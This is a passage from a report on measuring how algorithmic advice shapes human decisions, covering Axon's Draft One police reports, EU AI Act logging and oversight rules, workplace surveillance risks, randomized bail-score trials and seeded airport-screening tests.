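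Axon has since changed the product. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. It is off by default, so a California department that never turns it on would need another way to save its drafts. The software still does not save the versions an officer edits, but it now offers a report on use across a department, which addresses one of EFF's complaints.

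Departments also need to check the deletion rules. One option deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the footage it was based on, which would break California's law if the department keeps the report longer than the footage. In Axon's own records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case deletes the original draft, unless the department has downloaded a copy.

Fresno's police department told KVPR in October 2025 that Draft One already produced the disclosure and audit trail, and that the department was working with its vendor on storing first drafts. That was before the law took effect, and one department's plan is little evidence of how many California departments now keep their drafts.

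Officers can also type or dictate details before Draft One writes the draft. These notes are the closest thing in the process to a first judgement, but Axon does not store them. The log records only that the officer provided some. A saved draft can therefore mix the officer's account with the software's, and a reader cannot separate them.

The audit trail also includes the incident details an officer enters with each request, which are more informative. By default, Draft One will not write reports on felonies or arrests. From the logged details, a supervisor can see whether an officer was refused a draft, changed the details and tried again, which the finished reports would not show.

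Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, gives another reason to keep the original draft. Companies that sell other police technology may want reports to omit that technology or describe it favourably. Investigators could look for this pattern by comparing original drafts with the footage.

Even when a log keeps both the draft and the edited version, the number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully an officer checked the draft. Axon is developing a way for Draft One to learn each department's style so that officers have less to change. Even a careful officer might then make very few edits.

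### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and the courts. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.

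The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article lists no specific fields for a system that ranks job applicants.

Article 12 does not mention first judgements, and a company could probably comply without recording any. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. From a log with only those fields, a reader could not tell the insurer whose system changed five decisions from the one whose system changed 40.

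*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises a draft international standard under which human interventions would trigger a log entry. Such a log would record a nurse overriding the system's advice, but it might not record a nurse quietly dropping their own view to match the advice, so it could miss the decisions the system influenced most.

The Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can technically meet the recording duty without showing that such oversight was possible.

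Logging what the software does takes fairly little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up a logging tool for its language model in about 32 person-hours. The tool recorded the model's activity but identified users only by organisation, not as individual reviewers. Identifying each reviewer would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with the reviewers' privacy.

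Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the limit. Six months is short for studying influence, because a nurse's decision in January may count in an appraisal in December, and the insurer could have deleted the log by then.

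None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore install a system in 2027 and never be subject to the logging rules, provided it doesn't significantly change the design.

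Mahale points out that the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act does not require the logs that could support an explanation until 16 months after that date.

### When logs become staff surveillance

A log detailed enough to show influence also shows a lot about the employee. An insurer could use first judgements to find the nurses most inclined to approve long stays, and pressure them even if their final decisions match the advice. NaviHealth's managers already tracked case managers' results month by month. A newsletter from Axon (2025) promotes Draft One reports that give figures for each user as a way to "identify champions" and target support. A police chief could use the same figures to find officers who avoid the software.

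Nurses may not always record their real first judgement. After a few months, a nurse may know that the system recommends 14 days for most broken hips, and enter 14 before the advice appears. The log would then show no influence, although the number came from the system. A nurse in a hurry might instead enter 20 for every patient, which could make the system look more influential than it is. Reviewers can catch some of this by checking how long nurses took to enter their first judgements and whether those judgements vary with the patients' conditions.

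Departments that use Axon's Draft One can require officers to change at least 10% of the words in a draft, and Axon counts moving words as a change. An officer with a 400-word draft could meet that requirement just by moving 40 words, without checking any facts.

Recording first judgements also takes time. If each one takes two minutes and a nurse handles 30 files a day, the nurse loses an hour a day. Asking for a first judgement on a random 10% of files cuts this to six minutes. The software has to choose the files, because nurses might pick the easy ones, and it has to hide the advice until the nurse has answered. Committing to a judgement may change what the nurse decides, so decisions on the sampled files may not perfectly represent decisions on the rest.

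A sample of this size is enough to measure a team. With 50 nurses, it would produce 150 first judgements a day. A single day's estimate would usually be within about eight percentage points of the true figure if the advice changed 40% of decisions, and within four if it changed 5%. The insurer could learn almost nothing about an individual nurse from a day's three files, but after a month it would have about 60 for each nurse, so sampling alone does not prevent surveillance.

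Limits on access can help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends restricting logs to stated purposes, granting access by role and setting rules for deletion. It also suggests giving people different views of the same record. At an insurer, supervisors might see only team totals, an auditor individual cases with codes instead of names, and a patient who disputes a decision the record of their own case. In a team of three, however, even the totals could reveal who did what.

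An outside auditor or a body that includes staff representatives, rather than the employer, could hold the list that connects codes to names. If this custodian also kept a copy of the log, the insurer could not quietly delete records that made its system look bad. The custodian could also match decisions to appraisals without showing supervisors anyone's first judgements. Draft One leaves more control with the police department, whose administrators decide whether to keep the drafts, although the software logs downloads, deletions and changes to the settings.

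Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not itself stop employers from using the logs in appraisals. Data protection law may separately restrict that use.

Complete anonymity would also cause problems. A patient may need to know who refused their care, and a nurse accused of negligence may need the record as a defence. The employer also has a fair claim to know about a nurse who approves every file in five seconds. The custodian could release names in such cases under rules agreed with staff in advance, but nurses will record honest first judgements only if they trust the employer to follow those rules.

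## How audits and experiments measure influence

A log cannot show what nurses would decide if they had never used the system. To estimate that, an auditor needs similar decisions that the system did not affect. Decisions from before the system arrived are the easiest to find, but other things usually change when it arrives.

### Before and after

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 along with other changes to its bail policy. Afterwards, judges relied less on money bail and fewer defendants stayed in jail. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that most of the change in release conditions came at a step before staff had produced the risk score, so the score could have had at most a small effect on how judges set those conditions.

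A before-and-after comparison can also miss a real effect. If an insurer's patients were sicker and needed more care in the year it adopted a system, refusals might otherwise have fallen, so an unchanged refusal rate would hide the system's influence.

### Outcomes nobody observes

It is even harder to tell whether the decisions were right, because people usually see only the outcome of the option they chose. *Simple rules for complex decisions* describes a large set of American bail cases in which judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those released missed court. No one could observe how many of the other 31% would have missed court if they had also been released without bail.

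Nobody knows how many of the other 310 would have missed court if judges had released them without bail, because more than half stayed in jail and the rest had money at stake. If judges had released all 1,000 this way, the share missing court could have been from about 10% to 41%.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it arises well beyond criminal justice, especially where a decision screens people in or out. An insurer that stops paying for a patient's rehabilitation can find out whether the patient returned to hospital, but not whether another week of care would have prevented a return.

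*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial solution for courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and six miss court, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 12 miss court. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 defendants account for six missed court dates, a rate of 30%. This comparison cannot provide a rate for the 20 defendants whom both judges would detain.

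### Advice that confirms itself

Following a prediction can make it come true. Suppose a tool predicts a 14-day stay for 100 patients, the insurer stops paying on day 14, and 70 of them go home that day. The tool appears exactly right for 70% of the patients. If the insurer had hidden the prediction for 100 similar patients and only 25 had left on day 14, most of that apparent accuracy would have come from people acting on the prediction.

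Advice can also make an accurate prediction look wrong. If a system warns that a patient will relapse and the doctor prevents it with extra care, the records show a false alarm. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that many prediction methods mistakenly assume that decisions do not affect the outcomes used to judge them. For a discharge date, a better test would use an outcome that the insurer does not set, such as whether the patient could climb stairs on leaving. The auditor would then compare patients whose nurses saw the prediction with those whose nurses did not.

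### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to compare decisions made with and without advice is to hide the advice in some cases. For example, software that advises nurses can prepare advice for every case, then randomly show or hide it. The auditor compares the two groups of cases as they were assigned, even if a few nurses learned the hidden advice from a colleague, because leaving those cases out could make the groups differ in other ways.

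Suppose an insurer shows the advice in 1,000 cases and withholds it in 1,000 others. Nurses refuse 230 requests in the first group and 150 in the second, or 23% and 15%. The estimated effect of showing the advice is 8 percentage points, or about 80 extra refusals per 1,000 cases. Chance could have made the groups slightly different, so the auditor also calculates a standard error:

√(0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points

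A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, which gives roughly 4.6 to 11.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 100 cases in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −3 to 19 points, and the auditor could not rule out that the advice had no effect.

The trial does not show whether the 80 extra refusals were wrong. The advice might have helped nurses spot unnecessary care. Clinicians could check this by reviewing refusals from both groups without knowing which group each case came from.

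### Two trials of a bail score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judge a printout of the defendant's risk scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

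The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. The experiment therefore measured what the printout added to an ordinary hearing.

An early analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues show how often the judge set money bail:

| What the system recommended | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
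|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Money bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

The judge set money bail more often when the printout recommended it, a rise of 8.3 points with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. The judge set it somewhat less often when the printout recommended release, but that 3.4-point fall is small enough to be chance. The overall rate of money bail hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at the last row would have found no influence.

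Random assignment also lets researchers compare the number of mistakes in the two groups, despite the selective-labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 750, of whom 590 stay out of trouble and 160 do not. With advice, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 stay out of trouble and 140 do not. Because the groups are alike, about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. With advice, the judge released 30 fewer of these people, so 30 more got bail they did not need, but the judge also released 20 fewer people who got into trouble. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the advice added a net ten mistakes per 1,000 cases.

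With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes when the recommendations were available. They also estimated that automatically following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than leaving the decision to the judge.

The full trial led to a similar conclusion. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that court commissioners, who decide bail in Dane County, moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% without money bail when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. The prosecution and defence also had the printout, so the lawyers' arguments may explain some of the difference.

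The printouts influenced decisions but did not measurably improve the results. In the group with printouts, 28% of defendants committed a new offence, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was because the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well and because the type of bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of people.

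The same tool had a different effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial of 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges released about 18% of defendants without bail when they did not see the assessment and 24% when they did. The recommendations were generally more lenient than the judges in Utah and generally harsher than the judges in Dane County. The direction of the influence depended on how strict the judges already were.

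Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends partly on how much harm bail does. Imai and colleagues found a stronger case for showing the assessment when they assumed bail does more harm.

### When the trial changes how people respond

A judge who sees advice in half of all cases may treat it differently from one who sees it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes three ways a trial's design could affect how readily people follow advice.

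- **Exposure.** Judges who want to treat all defendants consistently may ignore a score that they see only some of the time.
- **Capacity.** Judges who see many "high risk" warnings may stop responding to them.
- **Trust.** Judges who see the system make mistakes may follow it less.

A trial that shows advice in a random half of each judge's cases can misestimate the effect of showing it in every case, because judges may follow advice more or less often when they see it more frequently. Suppose the system would detain 20 more defendants per 100 than judges would on their own. When judges disagree with the system, they switch to its recommendation 70% of the time if they see advice in every case, but only 50% of the time if they see it in half. Showing advice in every case would then raise detentions by 14 percentage points, but the trial would measure an increase of only 10. If judges instead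 tire of frequent warnings and follow them less often, the trial would overestimate the effect.

Raji and Liu tested these ideas in simulations based on the Dane County data. In one, judges followed the score only if they had seen it in more than 60% of their cases. Changing how often each judge saw the score changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The judges were simulated, so the results show that the problem could be large but don't establish that it was in Dane County.

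The Dane County researchers looked for signs that one case affected the next and found none. Their test rearranged the order of the cases, but the judge would still have seen the score in about half of them in any order, so Raji and Liu argue that the test could not detect the effect of exposure to the score. A better test would show some judges the score in every case and never show it to others, then compare the results with a trial that randomises each judge's cases.

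### Targets that remain when the advice is hidden

Hiding advice does not remove an employer's pressure to agree with it. In the insurance trial, suppose a nurse is appraised on keeping patients' stays close to the predictions. The nurse still has that target when a prediction is hidden, and may guess the prediction or refuse more requests overall to be safe. Refusals then rise in both groups, so the difference between the groups does not include this part of the influence.

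To measure it, the insurer could assign whole offices at random to one of four arrangements, with or without advice and with or without a target. The refusal rates might look like this:

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 10% | 14% |
| Target | 15% | 23% |

A trial that hid the advice only in offices with a target would measure the same 8-point effect as before, but refusals are 13 points higher with both advice and a target than with neither. An insurer that could not remove the advice could still randomise the target. In this example, adding a target where nurses already see the advice raises refusals by 9 points.

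Randomising offices makes the estimate less precise, because cases from the same office tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 2,000 cases in the earlier trial came from 20 offices with 100 cases each, and 2% of the variation in refusals came from differences between offices. If ten offices saw the advice and ten did not, the interval around the 8-point effect would widen to roughly 2 to 14 points. To narrow it much, the insurer would need more offices, not just more cases from each one.

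### Staggered introduction and cut-offs

An insurer that plans to install a system in every office can still measure its effect by randomising the order in which offices get it. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 15% to 24% in the offices that start in March, and from 15% to 17% over the same months in offices still waiting. The rate would probably have risen by about 2 points without the system, so the system's estimated effect is the remaining 7 points. NaviHealth could have tested its tighter target this way by starting with a random half of its teams. Once every office has the system, no comparison group remains for studying slower effects such as loss of skill.

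Auditors can use a system's cut-off to measure its influence without random assignment. If a system flags requests that exceed the predicted stay by more than two days, an auditor can compare requests just above that line with requests just below it. The patients in the two groups should be very similar, so a jump in refusals at the line probably comes from the flag. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky used this approach.

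The result applies only to cases near the line, and it can be misleading if something else changes there. Nurses who know the rule might trim requests to avoid a flag, which would make the groups on either side less alike. An unusual number of requests just below the line would be a warning sign of this.

### Seeded cases in airport security

These comparisons don't directly show whether a person would notice a serious mistake. An auditor can test that with seeded cases, which have known right answers and are placed among real cases. For decades, airport X-ray machines have occasionally added a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. If the security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test image. After a test, the officer checks the bag again without the added image.

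In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat image projection tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests. Officers who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, which suggests the projected images measure a real ability. But officers generally caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real ones, so a 90% score on the projected images does not mean an officer would catch 90% of real weapons.

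Some projected images are easier to spot because they look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 officers on a simulated task and found that threats at an unnatural angle to the other items were easier to detect. About one image in six had this flaw. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that removing the flaw would raise the share of missed test images from 11.7% to 12.8%.

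Judging one person fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per officer were enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, if the images were hard enough. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average. If an insurance nurse handled 30 files a day and 2% of them were seeded tests, the nurse would need about 357 working days to complete 214 tests. Seeded tests would therefore be better for assessing a team than an individual nurse.

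An insurer could test whether nurses catch bad advice by giving them a fictional file in which the system recommends ending rehabilitation although the notes show that the patient cannot stand. The test would also need files with sound advice, or a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure the advice's influence, the insurer could give half of the nurses the first file without the recommendation. If 95% of them approved more care, compared with 70% of those who saw the bad recommendation, the advice would have changed the decisions of about 25% of nurses.

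### Reviewing a sample of agreements

Fictional files may be simpler than real ones, so an auditor should also review real decisions. Overrides get attention because somebody disagreed, but a mistake that the nurse and the system share can go unnoticed. The auditor therefore picks a random sample of decisions that matched the advice, removes the advice and the outcome from the files, and asks an experienced clinician to decide each case.

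Suppose a clinician reviews 200 requests that nurses refused in line with the system's advice, and would have approved 50 of them. That 25% disagreement does not prove the advice caused mistakes, since two clinicians often disagree anyway. The auditor needs a second sample, of refusals where the system also advised refusing but the nurses could not see the advice. If the clinician would have approved only 30 of 200 in that sample, refusals made after seeing the advice would appear less reliable.

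### Who can run an audit

The deployer controls the software, so it can run any of these tests, but it may have a reason not to publish the results. Other auditors are more independent but depend on someone else for access.

| Auditor | Access needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own software, case files and staff records | May stop a test or keep an unwelcome result private |
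| Regulator | Legal power to demand case-level records and order tests | May rely on data that the deployer collects |
| Court-appointed monitor | Court terms covering logs, staff interviews and changes to the screen | Limited to the issues and period that the court sets |
| Outside researchers | Random assignment by the deployer, and the files its staff saw | Usually need the deployer's permission |

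Airport security shows how a regulator can use a company's test results. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described plans to store American officers' responses to projected threats and download them every three months, so that the Federal Aviation Administration could judge how well security teams performed.

RealPage's monitor has enough access to check whether the company has removed a banned feature, but may not have enough to measure the software's influence on its users. A court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about nH Predict, and these may show pressure on staff. However, the plaintiffs cannot test the tool's effect by hiding its predictions in a random half of cases, because those cases have already been decided.

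Utah's courts gave the researchers there unusually good access to the material that judges saw, including police accounts, so they could take account of nearly everything behind each decision. In Dane County, researchers published the early data, which allowed Raji and Liu to examine the trial's assumptions. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the assessment's development, also helped to fund the research. The foundation therefore had an interest in a favorable result, but the researchers reported that the assessment had not improved outcomes.

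### The ethics of testing on real decisions

Withholding advice is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps. Defendants in Dane County did not clearly lose anything when the judge had no printout, and a Harvard ethics board approved the experiment. The county began giving judges printouts for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, four years before the final report found no benefit (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). A county could instead keep the comparison group until it had results.

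A hospital should not randomly hide a warning about a dangerous drug allergy, because the warning's benefit is obvious, but it could compare two versions of the warning. If the benefit is less certain, an independent committee could check the results during the trial and stop it if one group was clearly doing worse. An insurer could ask staff for a first judgement before showing them the advice, so that every case still gets the advice, although this would miss the effects of long use.

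An insurer that tests nurses with false cases should use fictional patients, because bad advice on a real patient's file could influence the nurse even after the software reveals that it was a test. The insurer should also make sure that no test triggers a letter or payment. Tests also take time from real patients. The officers in Buser and colleagues' study knew that their employer monitored them with projected threats, and nurses should know that test files exist, though not which ones they are. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. If an insurer did the same after a handful of files, the rewards and penalties would mostly depend on luck.

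## What human oversight can and cannot correct

An insurer can use seeded cases to measure how often its nurses catch bad advice, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not require such a test. It requires human oversight, which means people monitor a system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The article mainly concerns whether they are able to step in, and whether they do so depends heavily on their employer.

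### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is partly meant to address risks that remain after the AI Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

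The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An insurance nurse could have all five abilities and still face obstacles:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Obstacle that could remain for a nurse |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The nurse never hears what happened to patients after they went home |
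| Stay aware of automation bias | The nurse knows about it but has three minutes for each file |
| Interpret the output correctly | The nurse reads "14 days" as an estimate, but a supervisor treats it as a deadline |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular situation | Each override counts against the nurse in an appraisal |
| Stop the system safely | Stopping the software leaves the staff target in place |

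The law sets only a modest duty on automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, and a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must also ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that punished nurses for justified overrides would arguably be denying them that authority.

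Like the Act's logging rules, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Union postponed them partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Regulators therefore have not yet ruled on what counts as effective oversight.

### Green's critique

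Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can make matters worse. It cites evidence that people often cannot do what the policies expect. A promise of human review can still reassure the public and make a poor system look safe enough to adopt. If the system then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

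An agency might adopt a tool that gives the wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases because it expects staff to correct most of those mistakes. If staff correct 40 but also reverse 30 pieces of good advice, 90 decisions are still wrong. Review has reduced the number of wrong decisions by a tenth, and the agency can blame an employee for each one that remains.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger, an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. After an accident, the same problem becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

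Experiments can test the part of Green's argument about how many mistakes reviewers catch, but the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test. Researchers would need evidence that agencies adopted systems they would otherwise have rejected, and agencies seldom record what they would have done under different rules.

### When reviewers do catch mistakes

A defender of oversight can reply that an imperfect reviewer may still be better than none. Call workers in Allegheny County often corrected faulty risk scores, a case Green also discusses. Doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward would have stopped most of the unsafe doses. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, drivers have also successfully intervened when their self-driving cars got into danger.

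The call workers and the doctors had useful knowledge of their own. A nurse who saw a patient fail to climb the stairs that morning knows something that a prediction based on last week's records does not include. Developers can add more data, but they cannot foresee every fact that will matter in each case.

Appeals let the person affected supply missing facts. When patients or their providers appealed UnitedHealthcare's refusals to cover nursing-home care, the company reversed nearly all of them. But appeals correct few mistakes if hardly anyone files one, as the patients suing the company allege.

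Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers and interviewed union representatives at eight British call centres, where software rates the mood of conversations with customers. At some centres, workers can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them. This is some evidence that appeals can make a system more acceptable to the people it judges, but it doesn't show that the managers' corrections were right, and many managers seemed to understand little about how the scoring worked.

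Green's critique and this reply are largely compatible. Oversight works in some places and fails in others, so the main dispute is about who has to prove what before a system goes into use. Walter (2023) argues that institutions should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the task, and Green would likewise require an agency to show evidence for its oversight plan. A defender could object that evidence takes time to collect and that somebody should watch the system meanwhile. That is a good reason to keep reviewers during a trial, but a weaker reason to launch a risky system before anyone has tested those reviewers.

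### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. To measure job performance, they had applicants add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure creditworthiness, they lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let the applicant decide how much to pay back.

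The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants. 460 worked without AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. Those with a model also saw the grade it gave each applicant and how much each characteristic contributed to that grade. The researchers told people with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

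The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Italians and Germans each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people's own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025) reports that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, while the fair AI made choices less discriminatory against men. A company that tested only its software could miss both effects, because bias in the final decisions depends on the people as well as the model.

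The experiment is strong evidence that a general warning is not enough, but it was a hard test for human oversight. The professionals had no local knowledge to contribute, because the generic AI had all the same information about the applicants. People with the fair AI did have two facts it lacked, gender and nationality, but they were supposed to ignore both.

They may also have had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted performance correctly in about 92% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair AI, although the researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. Someone who cared mainly about pay might have followed the generic AI deliberately, and their choices alone would look the same as automation bias.

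Employers create a similar conflict. In interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers suggest that an employee is a weak safeguard against a system that serves the employer's goals. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions people reach with AI, giving staff data on their own biases and letting them justify overrides.

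### Remedies at the screen

A remedy that simply makes people rely less on advice can do harm. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, where the AI was right in 77% of cases, good advice raised accuracy by roughly 5.5 percentage points and bad advice lowered it by about as much. On average the advice therefore added

0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.5 ≈ 3 percentage points

A change to the screen that halved the influence of all advice would cut this gain to about 1.5 points, so a good remedy has to reduce the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice.

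Asking users for their own judgement before showing them the system's advice probably reduces the advice's influence, as the study of AI summaries of product reviews suggests. The evidence that this improves decisions is weaker, and the extra step takes time. Asking first makes most sense where the user knows things the system doesn't, as a nurse at the bedside does.

**Prompts that force reflection** make people stop before they accept advice, for example by making them wait or ask for it. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Ji, such prompts reduced over-reliance among 199 participants more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff might resist them or learn to click through. Explanations and practice may not be enough without such prompts. In an experiment described in The Parliament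 Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

The best evidence on displayed error rates is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, which combined ChatGPT's average accuracy with a traffic-light rating for each case. The ratings may account for most of the trial's effect, because they showed physicians which cases to check. The warning in the Joint Research Centre experiment, by contrast, applied equally to every pair of applicants. Ratings for each case are harder to produce, and a mistaken green rating could make bad advice more persuasive.

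**Showing a range instead of a single figure** could reduce the pressure to follow the advice as well as convey uncertainty. If the screen shows "10 to 20 days" instead of "14 days", a nurse who approves 16 is still within the advice and has less to explain. This benefit would disappear if managers still compared each decision with the midpoint, and a very wide range would give the nurse little help. An insurer could test this by showing each version to a random half of its nurses.

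The evidence on giving predictions without recommendations is mixed. In Kentucky, the recommendation itself seems to have influenced judges, so leaving it out can remove a source of pressure. But in the Dutch hospital, showing doctors the predicted risk did not reduce nausea until a recommendation was added. Leaving out the recommendation therefore seems more suitable for bail, where people disagree about how much risk to accept, than for preventing nausea with drugs whose effects doctors know well.

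A lighter workload gives people time to use what they know. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study covered only four small groups and was mainly about their experience, so it does not establish which approach catches the most errors.

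Reviewing each file for longer can add hours to the working day. If a nurse has 30 files a day, raising the time for each from three minutes to ten increases the daily total from an hour and a half to five hours. Spending ten minutes on only the ten most doubtful files would take an hour and 40 minutes, but the nurse would miss mistakes in files that looked straightforward.

Most of these remedies help people recognise bad advice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues cite a theory in which an effective overseer also needs the power to intervene, control over their own conduct and the motivation to do the job properly. A nurse who expects a reprimand for an override may know the advice is bad but lack the motivation to override it. **Protecting staff who override in good faith** addresses this problem. The support for it is indirect and comes from the simulated flight task, in which holding people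 accountable for accuracy reduced automation errors.

Protecting staff who override advice also makes some decisions less accurate, because people sometimes override good advice, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. An employer can limit these errors by reviewing samples of both overrides and acceptances, discussing the mistakes with staff and keeping the number of overrides out of appraisals. It could still discipline someone who invented a reason for an override or never opened the files.

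### Who can change the metric

Even a well-protected nurse can correct only individual decisions. Article 14 lets an overseer disregard the output "in any particular situation". A nurse who approves 16 days instead of 14 changes one patient's stay, but the system still learns from past stays and the insurer still judges success by the days it pays for.

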